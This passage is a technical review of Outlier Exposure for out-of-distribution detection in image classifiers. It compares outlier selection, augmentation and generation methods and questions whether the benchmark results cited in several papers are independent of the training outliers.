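The short fine-tuning in 2018 often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues then tried 50,000 images, or one in 1,600, and detection was only negligibly worse. The CIFAR-10 training set also has 50,000 images, so the outliers don't need to outnumber the known inputs.

Liznerski and colleagues went much lower, on a different task. Their one-vs-rest benchmark treats one class of a dataset, such as airplanes, as normal and all the other classes as anomalies at test time. Because the detector doesn't have to tell classes apart within the normal data, it can be a two-way classifier trained to distinguish normal images from outliers. Each class is used as the normal one in turn, and the final score is the average AUROC.

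On 30 ImageNet classes, the best earlier method reached 91.6% without outliers. The two-way classifier exceeded that score with about 256 random images from ImageNet-22K and reached 97.7% with the full collection.

Liznerski and colleagues compared this two-way classifier with a one-class method, which draws normal images towards a single point in feature space and pushes outliers away from it. Objectosphere does the reverse. The one-class method was better with very few outliers, but the two-way classifier did better from about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

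### A single outlier image

Liznerski and colleagues also trained detectors with only one outlier image. To find the most and least helpful images, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out new candidates and keeps refining the best ones. The table gives the average AUROC over ten ImageNet classes:

| Detector | Best single outlier | Worst single outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way classifier | 75.5% | 26.3% |
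| One-class method | 79.3% | 39.2% |

For comparison, an older one-class method without any outliers scored 61.1% on the 30-class version of the benchmark.

The 79.3% figure is optimistic because the search scored each candidate on the test data. Someone choosing an outlier without seeing the anomalies could also pick one of the images that made the detectors worse than guessing. For the one-class method, the best single image worked about as well as 32 random ones.

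The result also reveals a weakness of the benchmark. One picture cannot represent everything that is not a dragonfly, so if it is enough to rank almost four in five pairs correctly, the normal class probably differs from the anomalies in simple ways, such as typical colours and backgrounds. Consistent with this, when CIFAR-10 ships were the normal class, the best outliers the search found for the one-class method were all brownish outdoor photographs.

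CLIP did even better without outliers or any training on the task. It compared each picture with two captions, one naming the normal class and the other reading "a photo of something", and scored 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes. Some of the anomalies may resemble pictures in CLIP's very large training set, but CLIP makes so few errors on this test that the test can hardly show which outliers are best.

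The detectors needed more outliers when Liznerski and colleagues reversed the task, so that all classes but one counted as normal. The reversed task is closer to that of a classifier with many known classes, so the results with 256 images and with one image do not show that so few outliers would be enough for Outlier Exposure in general.

### Variety

To test how the variety of outliers matters, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The average AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. In their main experiments, the network trained without outliers had an AUPR of 59.2%, so ten classes seem to provide much of the benefit.

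Adding classes may also have added images, since each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training pictures and the paper does not report whether the total stayed the same. Two other results suggest that variety matters apart from the number of images. The whole of CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training pictures, as many as the reduced sample of Tiny Images, but the Tiny Images sample gave a higher AUPR, about 90%. (The two averages may cover slightly different test sets.) Using the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10, which belong to only ten classes, as outliers hardly improved a CIFAR-100 network.

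Variety mattered less on the one-vs-rest benchmark. Liznerski and colleagues found that results improved with more outlier classes, but that even one class worked fairly well. For example, a network trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting pictures that did not show automobiles, although the test included no beavers. Since training with a single outlier image can also work well on this benchmark, the result is only weak evidence that variety is unimportant in harder settings.

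### Realism

The simplest way to make outliers is to add noise to the known images. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Images from a generative model helped somewhat, but much less than real images.

The network could minimize the loss on the outliers by recognizing the noise, without learning anything about what the known classes look like. Real pictures can contain similar shortcuts, such as the traces of resizing in the experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

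Superficial differences can also give away outliers in text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their language models on news text from the Penn Treebank, which is in lower case. For the character-level model, they converted the outlier text, WikiText-2, to lower case and removed characters that do not occur in the Penn Treebank. Otherwise a single capital letter could have identified a passage as an outlier. They report that making the outlier text more similar to the known text in this way improved detection significantly.

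Once such shortcuts are gone, the exact source of the outliers may matter little. For the film-review classifier, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

However, outliers can be realistic and still not help. The house numbers that Lee and colleagues used as outliers for CIFAR-10 were real photographs, but they were all alike, and training on them made the classifier worse at detecting other outlier photographs.

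### Closeness to the known classes

Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as outliers also protected it against CIFAR photographs, but training it with the photographs did not make it robust to letters. At a threshold that accepted one photograph in a hundred, the network trained with letters and the entropic loss kept 98.0% of the digits, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. The main paper gives figures only for training with letters.

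Dhamija and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between letters and digits. A network can tell photographs from digits by their background or texture, but those cues don't help with letters, which also consist of a few strokes. To separate letters from digits, the network has to learn the shapes of the digits, which photographs also lack.

Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with photographs. In preliminary experiments with MNIST digits, training on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images raised the AUPR from 94.2% to 97.0%. Both findings can hold if most of this improvement came from unknown inputs that look less like digits than letters do, but the paper does not break the figure down by type of input. The far greater variety of Tiny Images may also have helped.

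Even in Dhamija and colleagues' experiments, training on close outliers did not always help a network reject distant inputs. Using letters as outliers helped the digit classifier reject photographs too, but using CIFAR-100 outliers with the entropic loss made the CIFAR-10 network worse at rejecting house numbers.

Outliers can also be too close to the normal data. In tests by van den Bergh and colleagues, using the letters i and l as outliers caused digit classifiers to reject many genuine 1s. In the single-image experiments of Liznerski and colleagues, pictures with colours similar to those of the normal class were more common among the worst outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight in training, detection improved on the hardest unknown inputs but became slightly worse on inputs such as noise.

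Some tasks still need outliers that closely resemble the normal data. MVTec-AD contains photographs of manufactured goods, such as screws and carpets, and its anomalies are defects. With all of ImageNet-22K as outliers, the two detectors of Liznerski and colleagues reached only about 66% and 70%, while a specialized method scored around 99%. Increasing the number of ImageNet outliers made almost no difference. A scratched screw looks much more like an intact screw than like anything in ImageNet, so a network can learn to reject all of ImageNet without learning to detect scratches.

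### Closeness to the unknown inputs

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that training outliers do not have to resemble the unknown inputs. In their best example, a network that classifies house numbers was trained with web photographs as outliers and tested on emojis. When set to catch 95% of the emojis, the network trained without outliers wrongly flagged 11.4% of the house numbers. Outlier Exposure reduced this to 0.3%.

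*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, that Outlier Exposure works well when the outliers overlap with the unknown inputs. Part of its evidence is a comparison between 300K Random Images and YFCC-15M, which is fifty times larger. The table gives the AUROC of MSP. The known classes are all of CIFAR-10 in the first six rows, and a subset of the classes in CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet in the others.

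| Unknown inputs | No outliers | 300K Random Images | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Textures | 91.4% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 90.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 95.5% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 94.9% | 98.5% | 94.4% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 94.3% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Remaining CIFAR-10 classes | 91.8% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
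| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 93.8% | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 90.2% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Remaining Tiny ImageNet classes | 79.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

Both collections raised the average on the six tests with other datasets, from 93.4% to 98.6% with the 300K images and to 97.5% with YFCC-15M. YFCC-15M did better than the 300K images on textures and on the Places365 scenes, possibly because cleaning had removed scenes from the 300K images. In the other four tests, the unknown inputs are new classes from the same dataset or, for two of the CIFAR-10 tests, from the closely related CIFAR-100. On these four, the 300K images raised the average from 88.9% to 93.2%, while YFCC-15M lowered it to 87.5%.

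The large differences on new classes all involve CIFAR, whose images come from 80 Million Tiny Images, as does the 300K sample. When outliers come from another source, as OpenImages did in the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the network can rely on differences between the collections, which do not help it detect new classes from the same collection. The 300K images brought no improvement on Tiny ImageNet, which is not part of 80 Million Tiny Images.

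The 300K images are close to the unknown CIFAR classes, as the paper emphasizes, but they are equally close to the known ones, so this comparison cannot show which kind of closeness matters. The two collections also differ in size, source and cleaning.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also measured, for each set of unknown inputs, the average distance from an input's features to those of its nearest training outliers. Detection tended to be worse when this distance was larger, and a second distance measure showed the same pattern. The paper reports that outliers close enough to the unknown inputs were hard to obtain for ImageNet-sized problems.

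But another experiment, described in the supplement, showed no clear relationship between distance and detection. It fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC-15M as the outliers and each of 24 datasets in turn as the known data. The suggested reason is that CLIP had already learned from the same pictures in its original training, so treating them as outliers may have damaged its features.

### Keyboards, porcupines and hamsters

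A small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates how training outliers can fail to represent some unknown inputs. The network learned to recognize two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and to assign pictures of cups and skyscrapers to a reject class. The test used the remaining CIFAR-100 classes.

The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The paper concludes that a reject class works only if the training outliers are very similar to the test outliers.

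The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the failure could be due to a lack of variety among the outliers as much as to a lack of similarity. Both outlier classes were man-made objects, so porcupines were the only animals in the training data. Any feature typical of small furry animals was therefore evidence for "porcupine". Including a few other animals among the outliers might have corrected this, even without hamsters or mice.

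The measure of similarity is also rough. The paper compared classes using BERT, a language model, which represents words, not pictures. If the input was only the class names, the representations of "mouse" and "keyboard" may have been close because both words can refer to computer equipment, although the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals.

### Established and disputed properties

There is good evidence that varied outliers help classifiers with several known classes. There is also good evidence that outliers should be realistic, in the sense that they don't contain shortcuts such as noise, resizing traces or capital letters. There is little evidence that using many more than 50,000 images helps. Training with 15 million Flickr photographs gave worse results on new CIFAR classes than training with 300,000 pictures from a more suitable source.

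The findings on closeness conflict, partly because papers differ on whether they mean closeness to the known classes or to the unknown inputs. Near unknowns resemble the known classes, so outliers that resemble those classes are likely to resemble the unknowns too. For near unknowns, the evidence mostly favours close outliers, as with letters and digits or with screws and their defects. For far unknowns, the results are inconsistent. Web photographs helped a house-number classifier recognize emojis as unknown, but TIN-597 did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier do the same with handwritten digits. None of these experiments varied closeness while keeping the number, variety and source of the outliers fixed.

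The same outliers can also have very different effects on different known classes. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Outlier Exposure, apparently with the same 300K images, raised the average AUROC on the six other datasets by about five points for CIFAR-10 but by less than one point for CIFAR-100. The small average gain for CIFAR-100 includes large changes in both directions. In the supplement, AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.9% on house numbers and fell from 79.6% to 73.1% on the resized LSUN scenes.

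Someone choosing outliers for a real system can compare them with the known classes, but not with inputs that nobody has anticipated. The outliers' closeness to those inputs therefore cannot guide the choice, although it may explain the results afterwards.

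## Can better outliers be selected or generated?

Some methods select the most useful outliers from a large pool, some alter existing outliers, and others generate outliers instead of collecting them. Papers on these methods usually report better detection than plain Outlier Exposure. But the choice of pool also strongly affects detection, so a reported gain is weak evidence that a method is better unless it and Outlier Exposure used the same pool.

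### Selecting outliers near the boundary

Most pictures in a large web collection look nothing like the known classes. The network soon learns to reject them, and further training on them teaches it little. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, therefore trained a reject-class network on outliers it found harder to recognize. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Draw 400,000 random pictures from the pool and compute the reject-class probability of each with the current network.
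2. Sort the pictures by this probability, so that those the network mistakes for known inputs come first.
3. Skip a fraction $q$ of the 400,000 and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on the known images and the selected outliers. For half of each batch, first make tiny pixel changes to the outliers that lower their reject-class probability as far as possible.

The third step is necessary because the pictures at the top of the list may belong to a known class. With 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool and CIFAR-100 as the known classes, FPR95 was 44.4% when nothing was skipped and 26.9% when $q$ was 0.125. It was 32.3% when $q$ was 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues chose using validation images.

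The fourth step protects against deliberate attacks. With CIFAR-10, tiny pixel changes to the unknown inputs raised the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 3.7% to 99.9%. Under the same attack, ATOM had an FPR95 of 20.6%. Selecting outliers without the fourth step still gave 99.9%, while training on randomly chosen outliers with pixel changes gave 44.3%.

ATOM relies on a single estimate of the boundary between known inputs and outliers, which may be wrong early in training. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) accounts for this uncertainty by using Bayesian regression to fit a linear function $w \cdot F(x)$ of the features. The target is 3 for outliers and −3 for known inputs, so the boundary lies at zero. The regression gives a distribution of plausible weight vectors $w$, called the posterior. In each epoch, POEM draws one $w$ from the posterior and selects, from 400,000 outliers, the 50,000 for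 which $w \cdot F(x)$ is closest to zero. It then trains the network with the energy margins of Liu and colleagues and updates the posterior with features from the last four epochs.

An outlier with $w \cdot F(x) = 0.2$ has an estimated 55% probability of being an outlier, compared with 98% for one with a value of 4, so POEM prioritizes the first. The next epoch uses a different $w$, so POEM may then select outliers near other plausible boundaries.

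Both papers used the same type of network and the same six test sets, but different pools. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, they report these FPR95 values:

| Training | Pool: 80 Million Tiny Images | Pool: ImageNet-RC (shrunken ImageNet photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure, random outliers | 49.2% | 19.5% |
| ATOM's selection without pixel changes | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| ATOM | 32.3% | 15.5% |
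| Energy margins, random outliers | – | 19.3% |
| POEM | – | 15.1% |

Selecting outliers from Tiny Images with ATOM reduced the FPR95 by about 12 points, but the same kind of selection from ImageNet-RC did no better than choosing outliers at random. Plain Outlier Exposure's FPR95 differed by about 30 points between the two pools, more than any selection method reduced it. These two figures come from different papers, so other training details may explain part of the difference. But when Chen and colleagues changed the pool within their own experiments, ATOM's FPR95 fell by more than half.

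POEM's improvement holds with a fixed pool. The fairest comparison is with energy-margin training on random outliers, because POEM uses the same loss. Selecting outliers with POEM lowered the FPR95 from 19.3% to 15.1% with CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 2.5% with CIFAR-10. Tripling the number of random outliers had almost no effect. But training with POEM took 10.3 hours instead of 5.0.

*Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) later found a smaller advantage, using Tiny Images as the pool for every method and a different type of network. With CIFAR-100, POEM reached 34.8%, against 36.3% for energy margins and 43.1% for Outlier Exposure. The paper also tested CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100 pictures, where outliers near the boundary should be especially useful. POEM accepted 35.1% of these pictures, while plain Outlier Exposure accepted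 29.4%.

Chen and colleagues prove that selection can reduce the number of known examples a detector needs, but their proof assumes that useful outliers surround the known data. A real pool may contain no outliers near some part of the boundary, and selection cannot add them.

### Mixing and moving outliers

Blending is a simple way to create inputs between the known classes and the outliers. MixOE, short for Mixture Outlier Exposure, dates from 2023 and is aimed at closely related classes, such as species of birds. It combines a known image $x$ of class $y$ with an outlier $x'$, and blends their targets in the same proportion:

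$$\tilde{x} = \beta x + (1-\beta)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \beta\, e_y + (1-\beta)\,U$$

Here $e_y$ gives class $y$ a probability of 1, $U$ is the uniform distribution and $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If an image is 70% sparrow and 30% outlier and there are 100 classes, the target is 0.703 for the sparrow and 0.003 for every other class. The network's confidence should therefore fall gradually as the outlier's share of the image grows. The method needs no outliers beyond those used in plain Outlier Exposure, so it is easy to compare the two methods on the same pool of outliers.

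Wang and colleagues move the outliers instead. Their method, DAL (Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning), prepares the network for every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training outliers. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. For each batch, DAL works as follows:

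1. Add a small random change $p$ to the feature vector of each outlier.
2. Adjust $p$ in ten gradient steps to increase the Outlier Exposure penalty minus a cost $\gamma\|p\|_1$, where $\|p\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes.
3. Raise $\gamma$ if the changes are larger than $\rho$ on average, and lower it if they are smaller.
4. Train the network with cross-entropy on the known images and the Outlier Exposure penalty on the changed feature vectors.

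If an outlier looks slightly like a truck, the second step may make its features more truck-like, and the network has to learn to stay uncertain about the altered features too.

Wang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the loss for unknown inputs. It contains the term

$$\alpha L_c \max\{W(D_{\text{unknown}}, D_{\text{out}}) - \rho,\; 0\}$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the unknown inputs and the training outliers, $\alpha$ is the weight of the outlier loss and $L_c$ limits how fast that loss can change with distance. At a distance of 12, a radius of 10 leaves only 2 in the bracket, and a radius of 12 removes the term. But a larger radius also forces the network to be uncertain over a wider region, which can eventually include known inputs, so other parts of the bound may grow. With large gradient steps and $\rho = 100$, training failed. The right radius depends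 on the distance to the unknown inputs, which nobody can measure in advance.

The comparison with Outlier Exposure used the same pool and type of network for both methods. DAL lowered the average FPR95 from 4.7% to 2.7% with CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% with CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100, most of the gain came from house numbers, where FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4%, and from the iSUN scenes. On the Places365 scenes, it fell only from 54.3% to 49.4%.

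DAL also had an advantage in tuning. The search ranges for its five settings allow 7,200 combinations, while the other methods kept the settings their papers suggested. More tuning might have brought plain Outlier Exposure closer to DAL.

### Generating outliers

Lee and colleagues trained their classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. They also trained the generator to produce images on which the classifier was uncertain. These images should therefore lie near the edge of the known classes, and the classifier learned to give them nearly equal class probabilities.

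Hendrycks and colleagues repeated this method with one classifier for all test sets instead of tuning a separate one for each. With CIFAR-10, the GAN raised the AUROC of MSP from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then raised it to 97.2%. With CIFAR-100, the GAN raised it from 67.2% to 69.3%, and real outliers raised it to 77.9%.

The final network had therefore trained on both generated and real outliers, so the 97.2% reflects both. Outlier Exposure did at least as well without a GAN in the paper's main experiments, so there is no sign that the GAN helped, although the two experiments used different networks. The comparison is also limited to the CIFAR datasets, because GANs at the time could not reliably generate larger images.

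VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), a 2022 method, generates feature vectors instead of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class, draws points from each distribution and keeps only the least likely ones. The network then learns to separate these points from known inputs by their energy. Generating feature vectors is much easier than generating images, but the vectors may not correspond to any image a camera could record.

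Two later papers tested VOS against real outliers. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025), in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, also tested ATOL, which generates images. The table gives the average FPR95:

| Training | CIFAR-10, Lei and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Lei and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
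| Ordinary network, energy score | 41.2% | 72.6% | 33.2% | 69.8% |
| VOS | 34.7% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 73.8% |
| ATOL | 12.9% | 64.7% | – | – |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.3% | 46.5% | 4.7% | 43.1% |

VOS brought a small improvement in one paper and none in the other. ATOL came much closer to Outlier Exposure with CIFAR-10, but still accepted three times as many unknown inputs. Real outliers were also clearly better with CIFAR-100. These comparisons cannot keep the pool fixed, because generated outliers replace it, so they measure the value of having real outliers as well as the quality of the generators.

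Dream-OOD, published in 2023, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, guided by a text description. It first trains an image encoder so that the features of each known image lie close to the diffusion model's representation of its class name. It then samples points at the edge of each class and uses the diffusion model to turn them into images, which serve as training outliers. The user doesn't need a collection of outliers, but the diffusion model was trained on a vast number of web images. That extra data, as well as the choice of where to sample, could explain a better result.

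### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

An object detector for street scenes draws a box around each car or pedestrian and treats everything without a label as background. It may therefore overlook a sheep on the road altogether, so there is no box for an outlier score to judge. To give a detector examples of such objects, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, painted unusual objects into ordinary street photographs:

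1. They asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene and obtained a list of 90, including animals, furniture and cardboard.
2. In each photograph, they chose either an existing object or an empty patch of road. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion then replaced it with an object from the list.
3. They checked the results with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for objects named in a text. If it found the new object, they tightened the box around it. If Stable Diffusion had merely painted another car in place of a car, they restored the original picture and label. If Grounding DINO found nothing, they deleted the box.
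4. They fine-tuned a detector on the edited photographs, with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

The main training set had 10,702 photographs with 15,604 synthetic outliers. The test photographs showed real objects. Ilyas and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws accurate boxes and raises few false alarms. On three test sets, their best detectors scored 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%. The best earlier method, which was not trained on outliers, scored 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

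They also retrained VOS on the same street photographs, without the painted objects. On the RoadObstacle test set, it found 2.9% of the unknown objects, while their method found 85.2% with the same known data. VOS only trains a detector to classify the boxes it already proposes, so the result is stronger evidence for training a detector to find outliers than for painting outliers into photographs instead of sampling their features.

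The kinds of object used as outliers mattered fairly little. Twenty of the 90 kinds also appeared in the test photographs, but removing them from the outliers lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points for one detector. For another, the largest drop was 3.6 points, and removing twenty kinds that did not appear in the tests lowered its precision slightly more on the same test set. Using a quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement. Without the tightened boxes, however, average precision on RoadObstacle fell from 46.9% to 1.3%.

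Ilyas and colleagues did not train a detector on real outliers, such as photographs of animals pasted into the same scenes. Their results therefore show that synthetic outliers can work in this setting, but not whether they work as well as real ones. Some detectors had also been trained before fine-tuning on COCO photographs, which have labels for sheep, dogs and several other animals.

### Outlier data that contain known inputs

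The unlabelled inputs that a deployed classifier constantly receives are a convenient source of outliers, because some of them belong to none of the known classes. But most of them usually do belong to known classes, so the network should not learn to treat them all as outliers.

WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022), learns from such a mixture without sorting it. It trains the network to flag as much of the mixture as possible, but the network may flag only a small share of the labelled known inputs and must still classify those inputs well.

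Suppose the mixture has 9,000 known inputs and 1,000 outliers, and the network may flag up to 5% of the labelled inputs. If the known inputs in the mixture come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the network can flag only about 450 of them. To flag more of the mixture, it has to flag outliers. The method fails if the known inputs look different in deployment, for instance because of a new camera, since the network could then flag them without exceeding the 5% limit on labelled inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* calls unlabelled data the most realistic assumption among the methods it compares, though its own mixture was about half outliers.

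WOODS also benefits if the unknown inputs in the mixture are of the same kind as those it is tested on. The standard test guarantees this, because a detector that will be tested on house numbers trains on a mixture of CIFAR images and house numbers, as *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) explains. With 90% known images in the mixture, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 7.8% for WOODS, apparently with CIFAR-100. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* tested WOODS at the same contamination rate, but with 300K Random Images as the outliers in the mixture, and the FPR95 was 59.9%. The test sets were not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from having the test source in the mixture.

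*Taylor Outlier Exposure* keeps the usual training procedure and changes only the penalty. It starts from the series

$$-\log p = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

and stops after $t$ terms. (The paper prints $n!$ instead of $n$, which would not give the logarithm.) Unlike the original penalty, the shortened one stays finite as a class probability approaches zero. As a result, it has little effect on inputs that the network classifies with great confidence, which are likely to be known inputs in the wrong pile.

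For example, take ten classes and $t = 30$. If the top class has a probability of 0.9991 and the others have 0.0001 each, the gradient on the top logit falls from about 0.90 under the original penalty to 0.003. If the top class has 0.55 and the others have 0.05 each, it falls only from 0.45 to 0.34. The method assumes that the classifier is usually less confident on true outliers than on known inputs. Where this is wrong, the method barely corrects the outliers that most need it.

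*Taylor Outlier Exposure* compared the methods at several contamination rates, always with 300K Random Images as the true outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 over six other datasets. Without outlier training, this average was 33.4% for CIFAR-10 and 74.7% for CIFAR-100.

| Share of known images in the outlier data | 95% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: Outlier Exposure | 28.1% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
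| CIFAR-10: WOODS | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| CIFAR-10: Taylor Outlier Exposure | 11.4% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100: Outlier Exposure | 82.3% | 78.0% | 57.8% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100: WOODS | 65.9% | 59.9% | 48.0% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-100: Taylor Outlier Exposure | 61.3% | 50.9% | 42.8% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

With CIFAR-10, plain Outlier Exposure performed almost as well with 10% contamination as with none. With CIFAR-100, heavy contamination made it perform worse than training without outliers. The new penalty helped most at high contamination, but with CIFAR-100 it also improved results by almost nine points when the outliers were clean, so it does more than reduce the harm from mislabelled images.

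Lei and colleagues found plain Outlier Exposure less robust when the outliers were CIFAR-100 pictures, which resemble the known CIFAR-10 images. As the share of known images mixed into the outlier data rose from zero to 30%, the FPR95 of Outlier Exposure rose from 18.0% to 37.7%, while that of WOODS stayed at about 22%. WOODS was worse on clean data but became the better choice once known images made up about 5% of the outlier data.

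Contamination also limits the methods that select or alter outliers, because known images in the pool lie near or inside the boundary. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* tested two such methods with the original penalty, using a pool that was half known images. One method resamples outliers, and the other, DivOE, creates harder ones. With CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 9.0% with the penalty alone, 8.8% with resampling and 9.2% with DivOE. With CIFAR-100, both methods made detection slightly worse.

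The shortened penalty is hard to tune because the best number of terms varies. In tests with CIFAR-10, it was 20 at 90% contamination and 30 at 50%. With CIFAR-100, it was 300, the largest value tried. Choosing the number requires validation data in which someone has already separated the outliers from the known inputs.

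## Is the test independent of the training outliers?

Suppose a network trains with pictures of apples among its outliers, and a test then shows that it rejects apples. This is weaker evidence about inputs nobody anticipated than if it had rejected something quite unlike its training outliers. An evaluation can keep the training outliers apart from the test inputs in three ways:

- They share no images, so no picture in the test is also a training outlier.
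- They share no classes. If the test contains apples, the outliers contain no apples at all, not even in other pictures.
- They share no source. The two sets come from different collections, which usually differ in things like search terms, cropping and compression.

A different source does not guarantee different classes, because two unrelated collections can both contain apples.

### What the 2018 tests kept apart

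Hendrycks and colleagues describe their outliers as "entirely disjoint from test-time data", but they removed only shared images. For the CIFAR networks, other pictures of the same kinds of object remained in 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR came from.

The Tiny ImageNet and Places365 networks were trained on outliers from ImageNet-22K. Taking out ImageNet-1K removed a thousand classes by name, but similar classes remained under other names. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's *In or Out?* (2023) points out that ImageNet-1K has classes for scales and cucumbers, while ImageNet-22K also has analytical balances and pickles. Some ImageNet-22K classes are also broad categories that include ImageNet-1K classes. A network tested on ImageNet-1K may therefore have trained on outliers of the same kinds, from the same source.

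The table shows some of the single test sets behind the averages in the 2018 paper:

| Known classes | Test inputs | Same source as the outliers? | Same source as the known classes? | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | yes | yes | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | yes | yes | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | yes | yes | 72.8% | 97.9% |
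| Places365 | ImageNet-1K | yes | no | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Places365 | Textures | no | no | 66.6% | 91.4% |
| Places365 | Emojis and icons | no | no | 82.7% | 99.9% |
| Places365 | Places69 (new kinds of scene) | no | apparently | 61.5% | 63.1% |

With Outlier Exposure, the Places365 network improved by 23.5 points on ImageNet but by only 1.6 points on Places69, which contains 69 scene categories that are not in Places365. When set to catch 95% of the new scenes, it wrongly flagged 87.3% of the known scenes before Outlier Exposure and 87.5% after. This failure is hard to see in the network's average AUROC of 90.6%, because Places69 is only one of eight test sets.

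The ImageNet test images and the outliers share a source, which could explain the improvement on ImageNet. But the network improved just as much on textures and by 17 points on emojis, neither of which comes from ImageNet. Unlike these three test sets, Places69 is close to the known classes. Its new scenes resemble the known ones in meaning and apparently come from the same collection, so the network cannot use differences between collections to detect them. ImageNet also consists mainly of pictures of objects, so the outliers may have included few scenes. We cannot tell from these results which of the three reasons matters most.

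The CIFAR-10 network's improvement on CIFAR-100 also has several possible explanations. The known classes, outliers and test inputs all come from Tiny Images, so differences between collections cannot explain it. The network may have learned the limits of its ten classes better, or its training outliers may have included the test classes. The results in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* favour the first explanation, because training on 300K Random Images also improved detection of CIFAR-100 classes, although cleaning had removed pictures of these classes from the outliers.

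However, a shared source and shared classes do not guarantee an improvement. In the reverse test, the CIFAR-100 network gained only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 with the same outliers and cleaning. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to vary the outliers' source and classes one at a time, keeping the known classes and test inputs fixed.

The 25-point gain of the Tiny ImageNet network may have another cause. Tiny ImageNet pictures are cropped closely around their objects, and Hendrycks and colleagues cropped the test pictures the same way "when possible", but they do not mention cropping the outliers. If the outliers and some test pictures were uncropped, the network could have detected both by their composition. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, the known and unknown classes both came from Tiny ImageNet, so they could not differ in this way,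 and neither outlier collection changed the AUROC by much more than a point. But those outliers came from elsewhere, so they may also have had less in common with the test classes.

### Known and unknown classes from one dataset

Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes removes differences between collections from the test. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, did this with three datasets. They compared Outlier Exposure, with Tiny Images as the outliers, to an ordinary ensemble of five networks that used no outliers:

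| Known classes | Unknown classes | AUROC, ensemble without outliers | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, digits 0–4 | House numbers, digits 5–9 | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes | CIFAR-10, other five | 80% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100, first fifty classes | CIFAR-100, other fifty | 78% | 74% |

Outlier Exposure was ahead only on CIFAR-10, where the unknown classes share their source with the outliers. It was furthest behind on house numbers, which come from a different source. But CIFAR-100 does not fit this pattern. An ensemble also often detects unknown inputs better than a single network, so without results for a single ordinary network, the table cannot show whether the outliers helped or hurt.

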